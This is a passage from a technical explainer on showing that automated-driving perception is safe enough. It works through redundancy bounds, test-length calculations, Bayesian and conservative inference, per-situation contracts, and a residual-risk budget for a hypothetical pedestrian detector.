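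A Mobileye paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), addresses dependence with a weaker condition:

P(both fail) ≤ c × p₁ × p₂

The number c limits how many times more likely the joint failure can be than it would be if the failures were independent. In the hypothetical vehicle, c is 10. In the paper, three subsystems vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each misses a danger with probability at most p, the vote misses it with probability at most 3cp², which is c times the bound for three independent systems. The same bound applies to false alarms, so the total probability of error is at most 6cp². For a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the paper concludes that about 10⁵ examples for each subsystem would be enough, instead of 10⁹.

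A moderate, known c does little harm. Each subsystem would have to achieve p = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ if c = 1, and p = 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ if c = 10. Testing to the lower value takes only about three times as much data. However, c could be far larger. If p is 10⁻⁵ and two subsystems always fail together, c is 100,000, and testing each subsystem on its own would give the same results as if c were 1.

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much data it would take to show that the dependence is small enough. For two channels with the same failure probability p and a correlation ρ between their failures,

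P(both fail) ≈ ρ × p + p²

The second term dominates only if ρ is smaller than p. For a tolerable joint probability of 10⁻⁹, ρ can therefore be no larger than about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Even if the true correlation were zero, showing that ρ is this small would take at least 2.7 billion observations of both channels together, about as many as a direct test of the whole system. Testing the channels separately therefore doesn't avoid the need for a test of that size, because their independence still has to be shown.

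Mobileye's paper replies that different sensors make different kinds of mistake. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and metal objects can mislead radar but not cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but Mobileye expects the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report objects that are not there. The paper also argues that an impaired sensor will make the vehicle drive slowly.

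The argument about camera and radar is convincing for weather, but it does not cover a small child behind a parked car. The argument about lidar is weaker, because fog can also remove the reflections from a real person, as in the simulated tests above. A sensor can make the vehicle slow down only if the vehicle detects the problem, which Tesla's warning system often failed to do in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

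Testing each channel separately is still useful because it finds that channel's weaknesses with a manageable amount of data, but it does not justify multiplying the two miss rates. Mobileye states that the chance of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' chances. To support this, it would have to run both subsystems on the same recordings and count the objects both missed. Checking only the objects the camera missed would still take a lot of data if those misses are rare. The hypothetical vehicle would need about 800,000 encounters to collect 100 of them.

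### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which engineers may multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. They started from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The main system has about 100,000 lines of software and had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut down the reactor.

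The backup might be so simple that it has no design faults at all. Nobody can be certain of this, so assessors give a probability p_B that the backup is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. This differs from a failure rate, because the backup either has such a fault or it does not, whatever the present demand. With p_A as the main system's probability of failure per demand, the argument runs as follows:

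1. The whole system fails only if the main system and the backup both fail.
2. The backup can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does.
4. The system's failure probability is then at most P(main system fails and backup is imperfect).
5. Once p_A and p_B are fixed, the existence of a fault somewhere in the backup says nothing about whether the main system fails on this demand. The bound is therefore p_A × p_B.

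Step 3 removes the problem of hard demands, because it already assumes the worst possible overlap. What remains is doubt about things common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared sensor. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for these:

P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

With their cautious example values of C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Even if p_A and p_B were both 10⁻⁴, making their product 10⁻⁸, the bound would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of C.

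The assessors' estimates of p_A and p_B may be related, and the paper cites a rule for handling this, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Under this rule, someone who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

A learned checker does not qualify. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a single failure in testing rules out a claim of perfection. The hypothetical vehicle's radar misses 1% of encounters, so p_B, the probability that it has any fault, is 1, and the bound is no better than it would be without the radar. The 1% cannot be used as p_B because it is a failure rate, not the probability that a fault exists. Passing every test so far would help a learned checker little, because confidence in perfection comes from simplicity and from proof against a specification, and nobody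 can specify a pedestrian in pixels or radar echoes. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, likewise restrict the product to special cases in which one channel is sufficiently simple.

Replacing the learned checker with fixed rules does not fully solve this, as an Airbus A300 showed in 1997. A monitor on the aircraft treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible readings from a faulty data connection. When the aircraft stalled and really did roll that fast, the monitor triggered a reset, as its designers had specified, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that how well a monitored property matches the real event varies from case to case, so engineers have to measure the match as reliability and cannot claim it is perfect.

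Some parts of a car could still be possibly perfect. A short program that checks whether a planned path crosses any object on a list is simple enough to prove correct, and engineers may multiply its p_B by the probability that the planner proposes a path that crosses a listed object. They can't credit the check with protecting a pedestrian who is missing from the list. Engineers may also be able to prove that a speed limiter never lets the vehicle exceed 20 km/h, but they have to measure how many of the remaining misses the lower speed prevents.

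## Estimating residual failures from tests and field data

The hypothetical vehicle is allowed at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ hazardous misses per encounter. Testers can infer the rate by counting misses over many encounters, but Burton points out that a lower target needs a more exact estimate.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose a vehicle fails with probability p in each encounter, independently of all the others. The chance that it gets through n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The test should be long enough that a vehicle with a failure probability of p or more would rarely pass. For a confidence level C, testers set the chance of passing to 1 − C:

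e^(−np) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ p

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. The hypothetical vehicle therefore needs about 600,000 encounters (3 ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁶)) without a hazardous miss. At 2 encounters per hour, this takes 300,000 hours. Ten test vehicles driving 10 hours a day would need more than eight years.

The 95% confidence level means that a vehicle exactly at the limit would pass the test only 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular vehicle meets the target, which also depends on what engineers knew about the vehicle before the test.

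A vehicle that meets the target can easily fail a test that allows no misses in 600,000 encounters. A vehicle with half the permitted failure rate would miss 1.5 times on average and have only a 22% chance of passing. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need about 1/28 of the permitted rate.

### Tests with failures

If the vehicle fails k times in n encounters, testers can calculate an exact binomial bound. The upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only 1 − C:

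sum over j = 0 to k of (n choose j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 1 − C

Here "n choose j" is the number of ways to pick j encounters out of n. For k = 0, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains, which gives the formula for failure-free tests. The table shows how long a test must be for the bound to equal the invented vehicle's target at 95% confidence.

| Hazardous misses in the test | Encounters | Hours |
|---|---|---|
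| 0 | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 | 475,000 |
| 2 | 1.26 million | 630,000 |
| 3 | 1.55 million | 775,000 |
| 10 | 3.4 million | 1.7 million |

A vehicle that is only somewhat better than the limit is more likely to pass a longer test. If the test allows 10 misses in 3.4 million encounters, the measured rate can be as high as 59% of the limit, but if it allows one miss in 950,000, the rate can be no higher than 21%.

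Testers have to choose the row before they start. If they plan for no misses but extend the test to 950,000 encounters when they see one, a vehicle exactly at the limit has two chances to pass and passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Each further extension raises that figure.

The Bayesian alternative treats the failure probability as uncertain and describes it with a Beta distribution with parameters a and b. After k failures in n tests, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with a mean of (a + k) ÷ (a + b + n). Starting with Beta(1, 1) means assuming that every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the vehicle never fails, this starting point requires one fewer test than the formula above.

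The result is a probability that the vehicle meets its target, and engineers can update it after every encounter. But they have to justify the starting values, because with Beta(1, 600,000), the invented vehicle would meet its target with 95% probability before anyone had driven it.

### Testing the radar on people the camera missed

The vehicle's detector misses people far more often than the whole vehicle fails, so engineers may hope to save effort by measuring the detector and the radar check separately. Suppose that in 30 encounters where the hypothetical detector missed a pedestrian, the radar also missed 3. The estimated probability that the radar misses a pedestrian the detector has missed is then 10%, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 24%. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the posterior mean is 12.5% and the 95% upper limit is 23%.

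At the estimated radar miss rate of 10%, the vehicle is at 2.5 times its target, as calculated earlier. At the upper bound of 24%, it would be at about six times its target. The lower top speed considered earlier would allow a miss rate of up to 13%, so the vehicle would meet its target at the estimated rate but not at the upper bound.

Without the lower speed, the radar can be allowed to miss at most 4% of the people the detector misses. To show this at 95% confidence, the radar would have to catch all 73 of 73 people the detector missed. The detector misses someone in 1.24 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters, so collecting 73 misses takes about 590,000 encounters. This is almost exactly the length of the failure-free test for the whole vehicle, because a failure in either test is an encounter in which both sensors fail. Splitting the calculation into two factors therefore doesn't shorten testing if testers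 have to wait for the detector's misses to happen on the road.

Targeted tests can produce misses faster. If testers on a track hide dummies behind parked cars at dusk, making them hard enough to see that the camera's detector misses one in ten, 730 runs will give about 73 misses. The result applies to the road only if these dummies are as hard for the radar to detect as the people the camera misses there.

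Suppose that on the road, 60% of the people the invented detector misses are partly hidden and 40% are standing in front of a low sun. The radar misses 15% of the hidden people and 2.5% of those in front of the sun, or 10% overall. A track test with only low sun would show 97.5% coverage, enough to meet the target, while a test with only hidden people would show 85%. Testers can combine the two results correctly if they know the 60:40 split. Even a rough estimate of the split helps a lot here. If 18 of 30 misses on the road involved hidden people, their true share could be as high as 75%, but that would raise the radar's overall miss rate only to 12%.

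### What breaks the formulas

The formulas assume that the tests are independent. With a camera that takes 10 images a second, a developer who counted each image as a test would reach the required 600,000 in less than 17 hours of recording. If the errors on m images have a correlation of ρ, the images are worth about m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) independent ones. Seven images of the same person with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1. Encounters can also depend on each other, for example if they happen in the same storm or at the same bus stop.

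Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, analyse what an assessor can conclude from tests that may be dependent. Their model has two unknowns, the probability x that a test fails and the probability λ that a test fails if the previous one failed. The tests are independent if λ equals x, and failures cluster if λ is larger.

In their first example, the assessor is 75% confident before testing that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵, and wants to show that it is below 10⁻⁴. Confidence rises as failure-free tests accumulate, but after a certain point it falls again. Even a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ should fail at some point in several hundred thousand independent tests. If it never does, another explanation becomes more likely, for example that the tests are too easy or that the procedure overlooks failures. A few isolated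 failures can therefore allow more confidence than none, because they show that the tests can reveal failures and that failures don't come in long runs.

Doubt about whether failures cluster can also limit confidence. For a reactor protection system that might have no faults at all, Salako and Zhao derive an upper limit of θ ÷ (θ + (1 − b) × φ). Here θ is the prior confidence that the system is fault-free, b is the required bound and φ is the prior probability of clustered failures. With θ = 70% and φ = 10%, confidence never exceeds 87.5%, however long the test.

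Labeling errors can make the vehicle's miss rate look lower or higher than it is. If the people who label the recordings overlook half of the pedestrians that the vehicle missed, the hypothetical vehicle needs 1.2 million failure-free encounters instead of 600,000. If they mistakenly label a post as a person in one encounter out of 10,000, a test of 600,000 encounters will contain 60 false misses, so someone has to review every apparent miss by hand. Testers should also insert recordings with known misses to check whether their procedure detects them.

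Finally, the formulas apply to a fixed version of the software. Retraining the network changes its failure probability, so earlier test results no longer apply to the detector in the car.

### Weighting results by situation

Test sets usually contain more difficult encounters than real driving does, because developers look for them. The overall miss rate on such a set is a poor estimate of the miss rate on the road until testers weight each situation by its share of real encounters, as in the earlier average over dry daylight and bad weather. Suppose testers run the invented detector through 20,000 dry-daylight encounters, half of them with partly hidden people.

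| Pedestrian | Share on the road | Test encounters | Misses | Upper bound (95%) | Upper bound × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden | 5% | 10,000 | 18 | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| In plain view | 95% | 10,000 | 0 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

The unweighted miss rate is 18 in 20,000, or 9 × 10⁻⁴. The weighted estimate is 0.05 × 1.8 × 10⁻³, or 9 × 10⁻⁵, which is a tenth of the unweighted rate.

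The last column shows where more tests would help most. The detector never missed a person in plain view, but these people contribute twice as much to the upper bound as hidden people because they make up nearly all encounters. Another 10,000 tests with people in plain view would lower their contribution by 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. The same number of tests with hidden people would lower that group's contribution by about a tenth as much, if the miss rate stayed the same.

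The weights are also estimates. If 10% of pedestrians on the vehicle's actual routes are partly hidden, the failure rate is twice the weighted estimate.

### A contract for every situation

In August 2026, Herd and colleagues published CUBICS, a method based on this kind of weighting. It extends the contract formalisation that Herd, Zacchi and Burton presented in 2024, which used a single contract for all conditions and fixed evidence. CUBICS uses the separate contracts described earlier, one for each situation, and updates them as new data arrive.

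The evidence for each contract takes the form of an opinion in subjective logic, a calculus that keeps belief and lack of knowledge apart. If the function succeeded r times and failed s times in a situation, the opinion is

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)
disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

The remainder, 2 ÷ (r + s + 2), is the uncertainty value described earlier. The base rate a, normally 0.5, is the probability of success assumed without evidence, and the expected probability of success is belief + a × uncertainty. On rainy nights, the detector in the BDD100K experiment found 218 people and missed 157. Belief is 0.578, disbelief 0.416 and uncertainty 0.005, so the expected recall is 58.1%. With a base rate of 0.5, this calculation is equivalent to updating a Beta(1, 1) prior.

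A second set of opinions describes how likely each weather and light condition is. The method multiplies these opinions to estimate how likely each combination of conditions is, then weights the contracts by these probabilities to obtain one overall opinion for the component. The multiplication requires the conditions to be independent, but fog and dawn often are not.

The vehicle may not be able to identify its situation with certainty, so the update rule divides each observation among the possible situations. If the vehicle estimates an 80% probability for situation 1 and 20% for situation 2, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count of situation 1 and 0.2 to that of situation 2.

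This rule doesn't use the failure as evidence about the situation. Suppose the hypothetical vehicle's sensors indicate dry daylight with 80% probability and heavy rain with 20%, and the detector misses someone. Because the detector fails 50 times as often in heavy rain as in dry daylight, Bayes' theorem gives a 93% probability that it was raining. The CUBICS rule would still assign 0.8 of the miss to dry daylight, which makes the estimate for dry daylight too pessimistic and, more dangerously, the estimate for rain too optimistic.

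Herd and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with known failure rates. The simulation had eight situations, defined by rain, wind and time of day, and ran for 5,000 cycles. The method started with almost no prior knowledge. Its estimates approached the true rates in all eight situations, but remained more uncertain for the rare ones. Because the method always received the current situation as an input, this test did not check the division of observations.

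The second experiment is the BDD100K test described earlier. The researchers trained the detector, YOLOv12-Large, for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and evaluated it on 10,000 validation images. Across all conditions, it found 16,101 people and missed 8,549. The table compares the uncertainty from pooling all results with the uncertainty from combining the separate contracts.

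| Object | Expected recall | Uncertainty, pooled | Uncertainty, combined contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 65.3% | 0.00008 | 0.0017 |
| Bicycle | 57.0% | 0.0010 | 0.0152 |
| Car | 77.8% | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |
| Truck | 65.8% | 0.0002 | 0.0048 |

Pooling the data and combining the contracts give the same recall, because both use the mix of conditions in the data set. The combined contracts show 15 to 25 times as much uncertainty as the pooled estimate, which hides both the lack of data in rare situations and the doubt about how often each situation occurs.

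The choice of base rate hardly matters where data are plentiful. For the 4,242 people on clear days, raising the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 changed the expected recall from 64.99% to 65.03%. For the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, the same change raised the expected recall from 21.7% to 28.3%.

The base rate matters much more at the failure rates a car needs. With the usual value of 0.5, each contract starts with the equivalent of one failure. If the invented vehicle never failed, its expected failure rate over all situations would be about the number of situations divided by the number of encounters. Reaching 5 × 10⁻⁶ would take 200,000 encounters with one situation, 1.6 million with eight and 205 million with 1,024. Engineers would have to merge situations or let similar ones share evidence. Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical models for this.

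They name other limits. The method assumes a constant failure rate within each situation, although misses may cluster in part of it, such as when people wear dark clothes at night. Old observations count as much as new ones, so the estimate reacts slowly if performance drifts. The researchers have not yet connected the contracts of several components.

CUBICS also handles only success or failure, while some guarantees concern the size of an error. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, propose a method for such cases. Their example is an unmanned aircraft whose network uses camera images to estimate how far the nose wheel is from the runway's centre line. They describe the error with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a probability distribution for it. From this they can derive the probability that the aircraft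 stays within its permitted offset. For the hypothetical car, such a model could reflect that a distance error of 1.2 m is nearly too large, whereas if we only counted errors above 1.3 m, it would be recorded the same way as a perfect measurement.

### Counting evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a vehicle before road testing. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge, but specifying a full Beta distribution means assuming far more than anyone knows. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a statement such as "we are 90% confident that the failure probability is at most ε". Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the required bound p.

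For a test without failures, the worst case puts the stated confidence θ at exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p. The vehicle is then either no better than the engineers believe or only slightly too dangerous, which makes the two cases as hard to tell apart as possible. Each failure-free encounter shifts the odds a little towards ε. The number needed to reach confidence C is approximately

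n = ln[C × (1 − θ) ÷ ((1 − C) × θ)] ÷ (p − ε)

Suppose the developers of the hypothetical vehicle aimed for a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the limit. The table shows how many failure-free encounters they would need for 95% confidence that the vehicle meets the limit itself.

| Confidence before the test that they reached 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Encounters | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.14 million | 570,000 |
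| 50% | 650,000 | 330,000 |
| 90% | 170,000 | 83,000 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles an automated vehicle must drive without a fatality to show that it is as safe as human drivers in the United States, who have 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The classical formula requires 275 million miles. Their method requires 69 million if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if only 10% confident.

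*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce testing to a feasible amount. In the last row of the table, prior confidence is high enough that no testing is needed, so the safety argument depends on the evidence for θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. For a vehicle whose safety depends on learned functions finding pedestrians, 90% prior confidence would be very hard to justify.

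The method supports much of what sceptics of road testing argue. Zhao and colleagues agree that operational testing alone is infeasible for extremely low failure rates, and that how to support strong enough prior beliefs remains an open question. No amount of failure-free driving can support a bound lower than ε. Failures also increase the mileage required. After one fatality, showing a rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile takes 1.15 billion miles with a uniform starting distribution, and 3.88 billion with the conservative method even at 90% prior confidence.

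The same approach can estimate how far an old test still supports a safety claim after a software update. Suppose version A drove 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to support the claim. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, B needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than A's 69 million because the calculation for A started from a strong prior belief about A's failure rate, while the one for B uses only the comparison with A.

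### Testing by clusters of similar images

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) studied how to test the network that detects obstacles for a driverless freight train on open track. Their design has three detection modules, each with two channels. Because they treat the channels as independent, an error rate of about 4% per network would be low enough to keep the whole system below 10⁻⁷ hazardous failures per hour at speeds up to 120 km/h.

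Testers still have to estimate the 4% precisely, and estimating it to within 0.1 percentage points at 99.9% confidence takes at least 367,702 random images. Peleska and colleagues object to this test mainly because the images may not be independent. The network may process two obstacles that look different to a person in practically the same way, so a large test set can leave parts of the network unused.

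They therefore group images by how the network processes them. Two images belong to the same class if a chain of small changes leads from one to the other without changing the network's classification along the way. The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Testers find the classes in the training and validation images.
2. They draw random batches of images, each large enough to contain every known class at least once.
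3. They calculate the share of missed obstacles in each batch, then the mean m and the standard deviation s of these shares over all w batches.
4. The upper confidence limit is m + t × s ÷ √w, where t comes from Student's t-distribution.
5. They add an allowance for classes nobody has found yet, and assume that the network misses every obstacle in them.

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, base the allowance for unknown classes on the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to get every type of coupon at least once. If a test is long enough that any unknown class would almost certainly have turned up, and none has, testers may conclude that they know all the classes.

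No public data set of real obstacles on railway tracks existed, so Peleska and colleagues illustrate the method with invented numbers. Ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, give 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of missed obstacles, which makes 165 classes, and there are another 165 for false alarms. If each class accounts for about 0.012% of images, testers need about 53,000 random images on average to see all 330 classes at least once.

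Some of this transfers to cars. Batches are useful if each one contains a separate day or route, because the differences between batches then reflect the dependence within them. Counting unknown classes as dangerous is also a sensible precaution. However, the confidence limit fails when errors are very rare. If no batch contains a miss, m, s and the limit are all zero, however large the test is. Engineers then need the exact binomial bound instead.

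The coupon argument also requires long tests. To have a 95% chance of seeing a class that makes up 5 × 10⁻⁶ of encounters, testers need 600,000 independent encounters, just as before. A street also has far more than ten types of obstacle. The train's designers can accept a 4% error rate only because they multiply the channels' failure probabilities. They test independence by checking whether the two channels rely on the same pixels, but channels that rely on different pixels can still both miss a child behind a parked van.

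### Estimates from vehicles in service

A fleet collects encounters much faster than test vehicles do. A thousand of the hypothetical vehicles, each driving 10 hours a day, have 600,000 encounters in 30 days. Before the detector controls the brakes, developers can run it in shadow mode, where it processes camera images from a human-driven car and its output has no effect. Herd and colleagues also suggest collecting such data from components that operate within a safety envelope, where other measures limit the effect of a wrong output.

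In shadow mode, developers learn of a miss only if something else, such as the radar or the driver's braking, reveals the person. If these other signs reveal half of the misses, the fleet needs 60 days instead of 30. The count excludes people who went unnoticed because they stayed behind the parked car. A human driver may also slow down earlier than the automated vehicle would, which gives the detector easier images. If the developers release a new network every month, they may never finish testing the current one.

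Counting how often safety drivers take over is a poor way to estimate residual failures. Zhao and colleagues explain that drivers intervene for harmless reasons, such as an uncomfortable ride, and fail to notice some dangerous situations. As the system improves, drivers may pay less attention and intervene less often even when they should. Even if takeovers have been falling, the latest update may have made the vehicle worse.

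Field data can show that an earlier estimate no longer holds. Suppose the invented fleet has 4 hazardous misses in its first 2 million encounters. The upper bound is 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, so the vehicle meets its target. The fleet then has 4 more misses in the next 100,000 encounters. The combined rate, 8 in 2.1 million or 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, is still below the target, but the recent rate is 4 × 10⁻⁵, eight times the target. A vehicle at the target rate would have 4 or more misses in only about one in 570 periods of 100,000 encounters. Something has probably changed, and combining the data would hide it.

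The manufacturer should therefore set a rule in advance, for example that 4 misses within 100,000 encounters invalidate the estimate. This fleet has 100,000 encounters every five days, so a vehicle exactly at the limit would trigger the rule by chance about once in eight years. With a threshold of 3, the manufacturer would detect a problem sooner but get a false alarm about once a year.

The estimate becomes invalid, even if no new misses have been recorded, when engineers retrain the network, change the camera, or set a new threshold in the input monitor, or when the vehicle's routes have a different mix of pedestrians. It also becomes invalid if an audit finds people whom the test labels missed. Engineers may be able to reuse part of the old evidence if they can show that the change left some situations unaffected. Until they have a new estimate, the vehicle should drive only in conditions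 and at speeds for which the remaining evidence is still sufficient.

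## Combining the measures into one argument

The hypothetical vehicle is now restricted to dry daylight and a top speed of 20 km/h, and it has an input monitor and a radar check. Its engineers have estimated the effect of each measure. They still have to combine the estimates, compare the result with the target of 5 × 10⁻⁶ hazardous misses per encounter, and decide how much to trust the result.

### Adding up the budget

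The residual failure probability per attempted encounter is

P = m × s × [w × p_in + (1 − w) × L × p_out] ÷ [w + (1 − w) × L]

- w is the share of encounters inside the restriction (80%).
- p_in and p_out are the detector's failure probabilities inside and outside the restriction (10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻³).
- L is the leakage, the share of outside encounters that the monitor lets through (2%).
- m is the share of the detector's misses that the radar also misses (10%).
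- s is the share of the remaining misses that the lower speed does not recover (30%).

The fraction is the detector's average failure rate over the encounters it attempts. A miss is hazardous only if neither the radar nor the lower speed compensates for it, so the formula multiplies the fraction by m and s. Both are conditional rates, so multiplying by them doesn't assume that the measures fail independently.

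| Measures in place | Hazardous misses per encounter | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone, in all conditions | 1.08 × 10⁻³ | 216 |
| Restriction with a perfect monitor | 10⁻⁴ | 20 |
| Restriction with the actual monitor | 1.24 × 10⁻⁴ | 25 |
| The same plus the radar check | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 |
| The same plus the lower speed | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.75 |
| All measures, with the radar at its upper bound of 24% | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 |

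On the best estimates, the vehicle meets its target. Out of a million encounters, it attempts 804,000 and has about 3 hazardous misses, where the target allows 4. But the radar's 10% miss rate comes from only 3 misses in 30 encounters, and at the upper bound of that rate the vehicle would have about 7 hazardous misses.

The margin is thin for other reasons too. If driving only in dry daylight raises the number of encounters from 2 to 2.67 per hour, as in the earlier example, the target falls to 3.75 × 10⁻⁶ misses per encounter, and the vehicle barely meets it. The formula also uses one value of m for all conditions. If the radar missed 40% of the people the detector misses in leaked encounters, and still 10% in dry daylight, the result would be 6.0 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the target. Engineers who expect such a difference should use separate values of m and s for each term of the sum.

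### Combining upper bounds

Engineers who use an upper bound for the radar should also use one for each of the other measured factors. However, multiplying several 95% bounds does not give a 95% bound on the product. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being below the true value. With three bounds, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 15%, so the engineers can claim only 85% confidence in the product. The actual confidence may be higher, because a bound well above its true value can offset one that is too low, but the engineers can't rely on this.

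The simple correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the factors. With three factors, each gets 1.67%, so the engineers calculate each bound at 98.3% confidence. The correction works even if the factors' data overlap. For 3 misses in 30, the radar's bound rises from 24% to 28%. The vehicle would then be at about twice its target, even with the other factors left at their estimates.

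The shares don't have to be equal. A bound based on plenty of data hardly changes when the confidence level rises, so the engineers could give 0.5% to each of two well-tested factors and 4% to the radar, whose bound would then be 25%. They have to fix the shares before seeing the results.

Engineers who describe each factor with a Beta distribution can instead draw a random value for every factor, multiply the values, and repeat this many thousands of times. They then find the level that 95% of the products stay below. The result is usually less pessimistic, but they have to justify the starting distributions and any assumption that the factors' uncertainties are independent.

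### Finding the weakest factor

Halving m or s halves the result. Halving a factor inside the fraction has less effect. Of the detector's misses, 80% occur in dry daylight and 20% in leaked encounters, so halving the detector's failure rate in dry daylight lowers the result by 40%, while halving the leakage lowers it by 10%.

The engineers also need to know which factor could be furthest from its estimate. The table changes one factor at a time to a less favourable value. The values for the radar, dry daylight and leakage are 95% upper bounds from small invented tests, and the other two are assumptions that the engineers have not yet ruled out.

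| Factor | Estimate | Pessimistic value | Hazardous misses per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's failures in leaked encounters | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Radar's share of misses, m | 10% | 24% | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Detector's failures in dry daylight | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Misses the lower speed does not recover, s | 30% | 50% | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Leakage, L | 2% | 6% | 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

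Any one of these changes puts the vehicle over its target. All five together would give 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, or 24 times the target, though it is very unlikely that every estimate is that far off. The largest effect comes from the detector's performance in rain and darkness that the monitor fails to detect. Testers could easily neglect those encounters because the contract excludes them.

### Options when the vehicle misses its target

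The right response depends on whether the best estimate exceeds the target or only the upper bound does. The hypothetical vehicle meets its target at the best estimate, but at the radar's upper bound it would have to prevent another 44% of its hazardous misses.

Gathering more test evidence helps if the radar's true miss rate is only 10%. To bring the upper bound on that rate down to the 13% that the vehicle can tolerate, testers would need roughly 300 cases in which the detector misses. Collecting these takes about 2.4 million encounters on the road, or about 3,000 runs on a track with dummies that the detector misses one time in ten. The dummies must be as hard for the radar to detect as real people. If the radar's true miss rate is 15%, more testing will only confirm that the vehicle fails.

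Engineers could quickly lower the speed again, to 15 km/h, though passengers would have a slower journey. At that speed the vehicle stops within 2.5 m, and the camera delivers 18 images of a person 10 m ahead before braking has to start, compared with ten at 20 km/h. If this halved s to 15%, the result would be 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ even with the radar at 24%.

A third sensor could add a different check, but it would have to catch 45% of the people whom the camera and the radar both miss. Many of these people are small or stand behind something, so a lidar on the same roof may miss them too.

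The engineers could restrict the vehicle further by keeping it off streets with parked cars. If this removed the partly hidden people who cause 90% of the misses in dry daylight, those misses would fall from 80 to 8 per million encounters, compared with 20 in leaked encounters. A better monitor would then help more than another restriction.

Burton lists several ways to **change the network**, including a different learning method, new criteria for the training data and a different architecture. Retraining can reduce the largest term in the sum, but the engineers then have to measure m and s again.

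If no combination of measures meets the safety target, the vehicle should not go into service. The network's developers may first renegotiate its requirements with the people responsible for the vehicle, as Burton and Herd's process allows. For that to work, the developers have to disclose the weaknesses they know about so that others can compensate for them.

### From test results to a claim about the road

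In 2022 Burton wrote the structure of such an argument as a formula, which treats each class of dangerous error k separately:

[E_k(S_k, M) ≥ VT_k and OT_k(S_k, M) ≥ DC_k, for every k from 1 to n] ⇒_ind 1 − λ ≥ AC

S_k is a sample of inputs that satisfy the assumptions, and M is the trained model. E_k measures a property of the model on that sample, such as the share of pedestrians it detects, and VT_k is the validation target for that property. OT_k is the share of class-k errors that the run-time measures detect, and DC_k is the diagnostic coverage they must reach. λ is the failure rate of the learned function together with its checks.

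Burton treats a lower speed as a measure outside the function and uses it to relax the acceptance criterion AC. For the invented vehicle, the lower speed raises the permitted failure probability from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.67 × 10⁻⁵. If the radar has a diagnostic coverage of 90%, the detector then has to find at least 99.983% of pedestrians in time. If the detector missed twice as many pedestrians as this allows, the radar would need a coverage of 95%.

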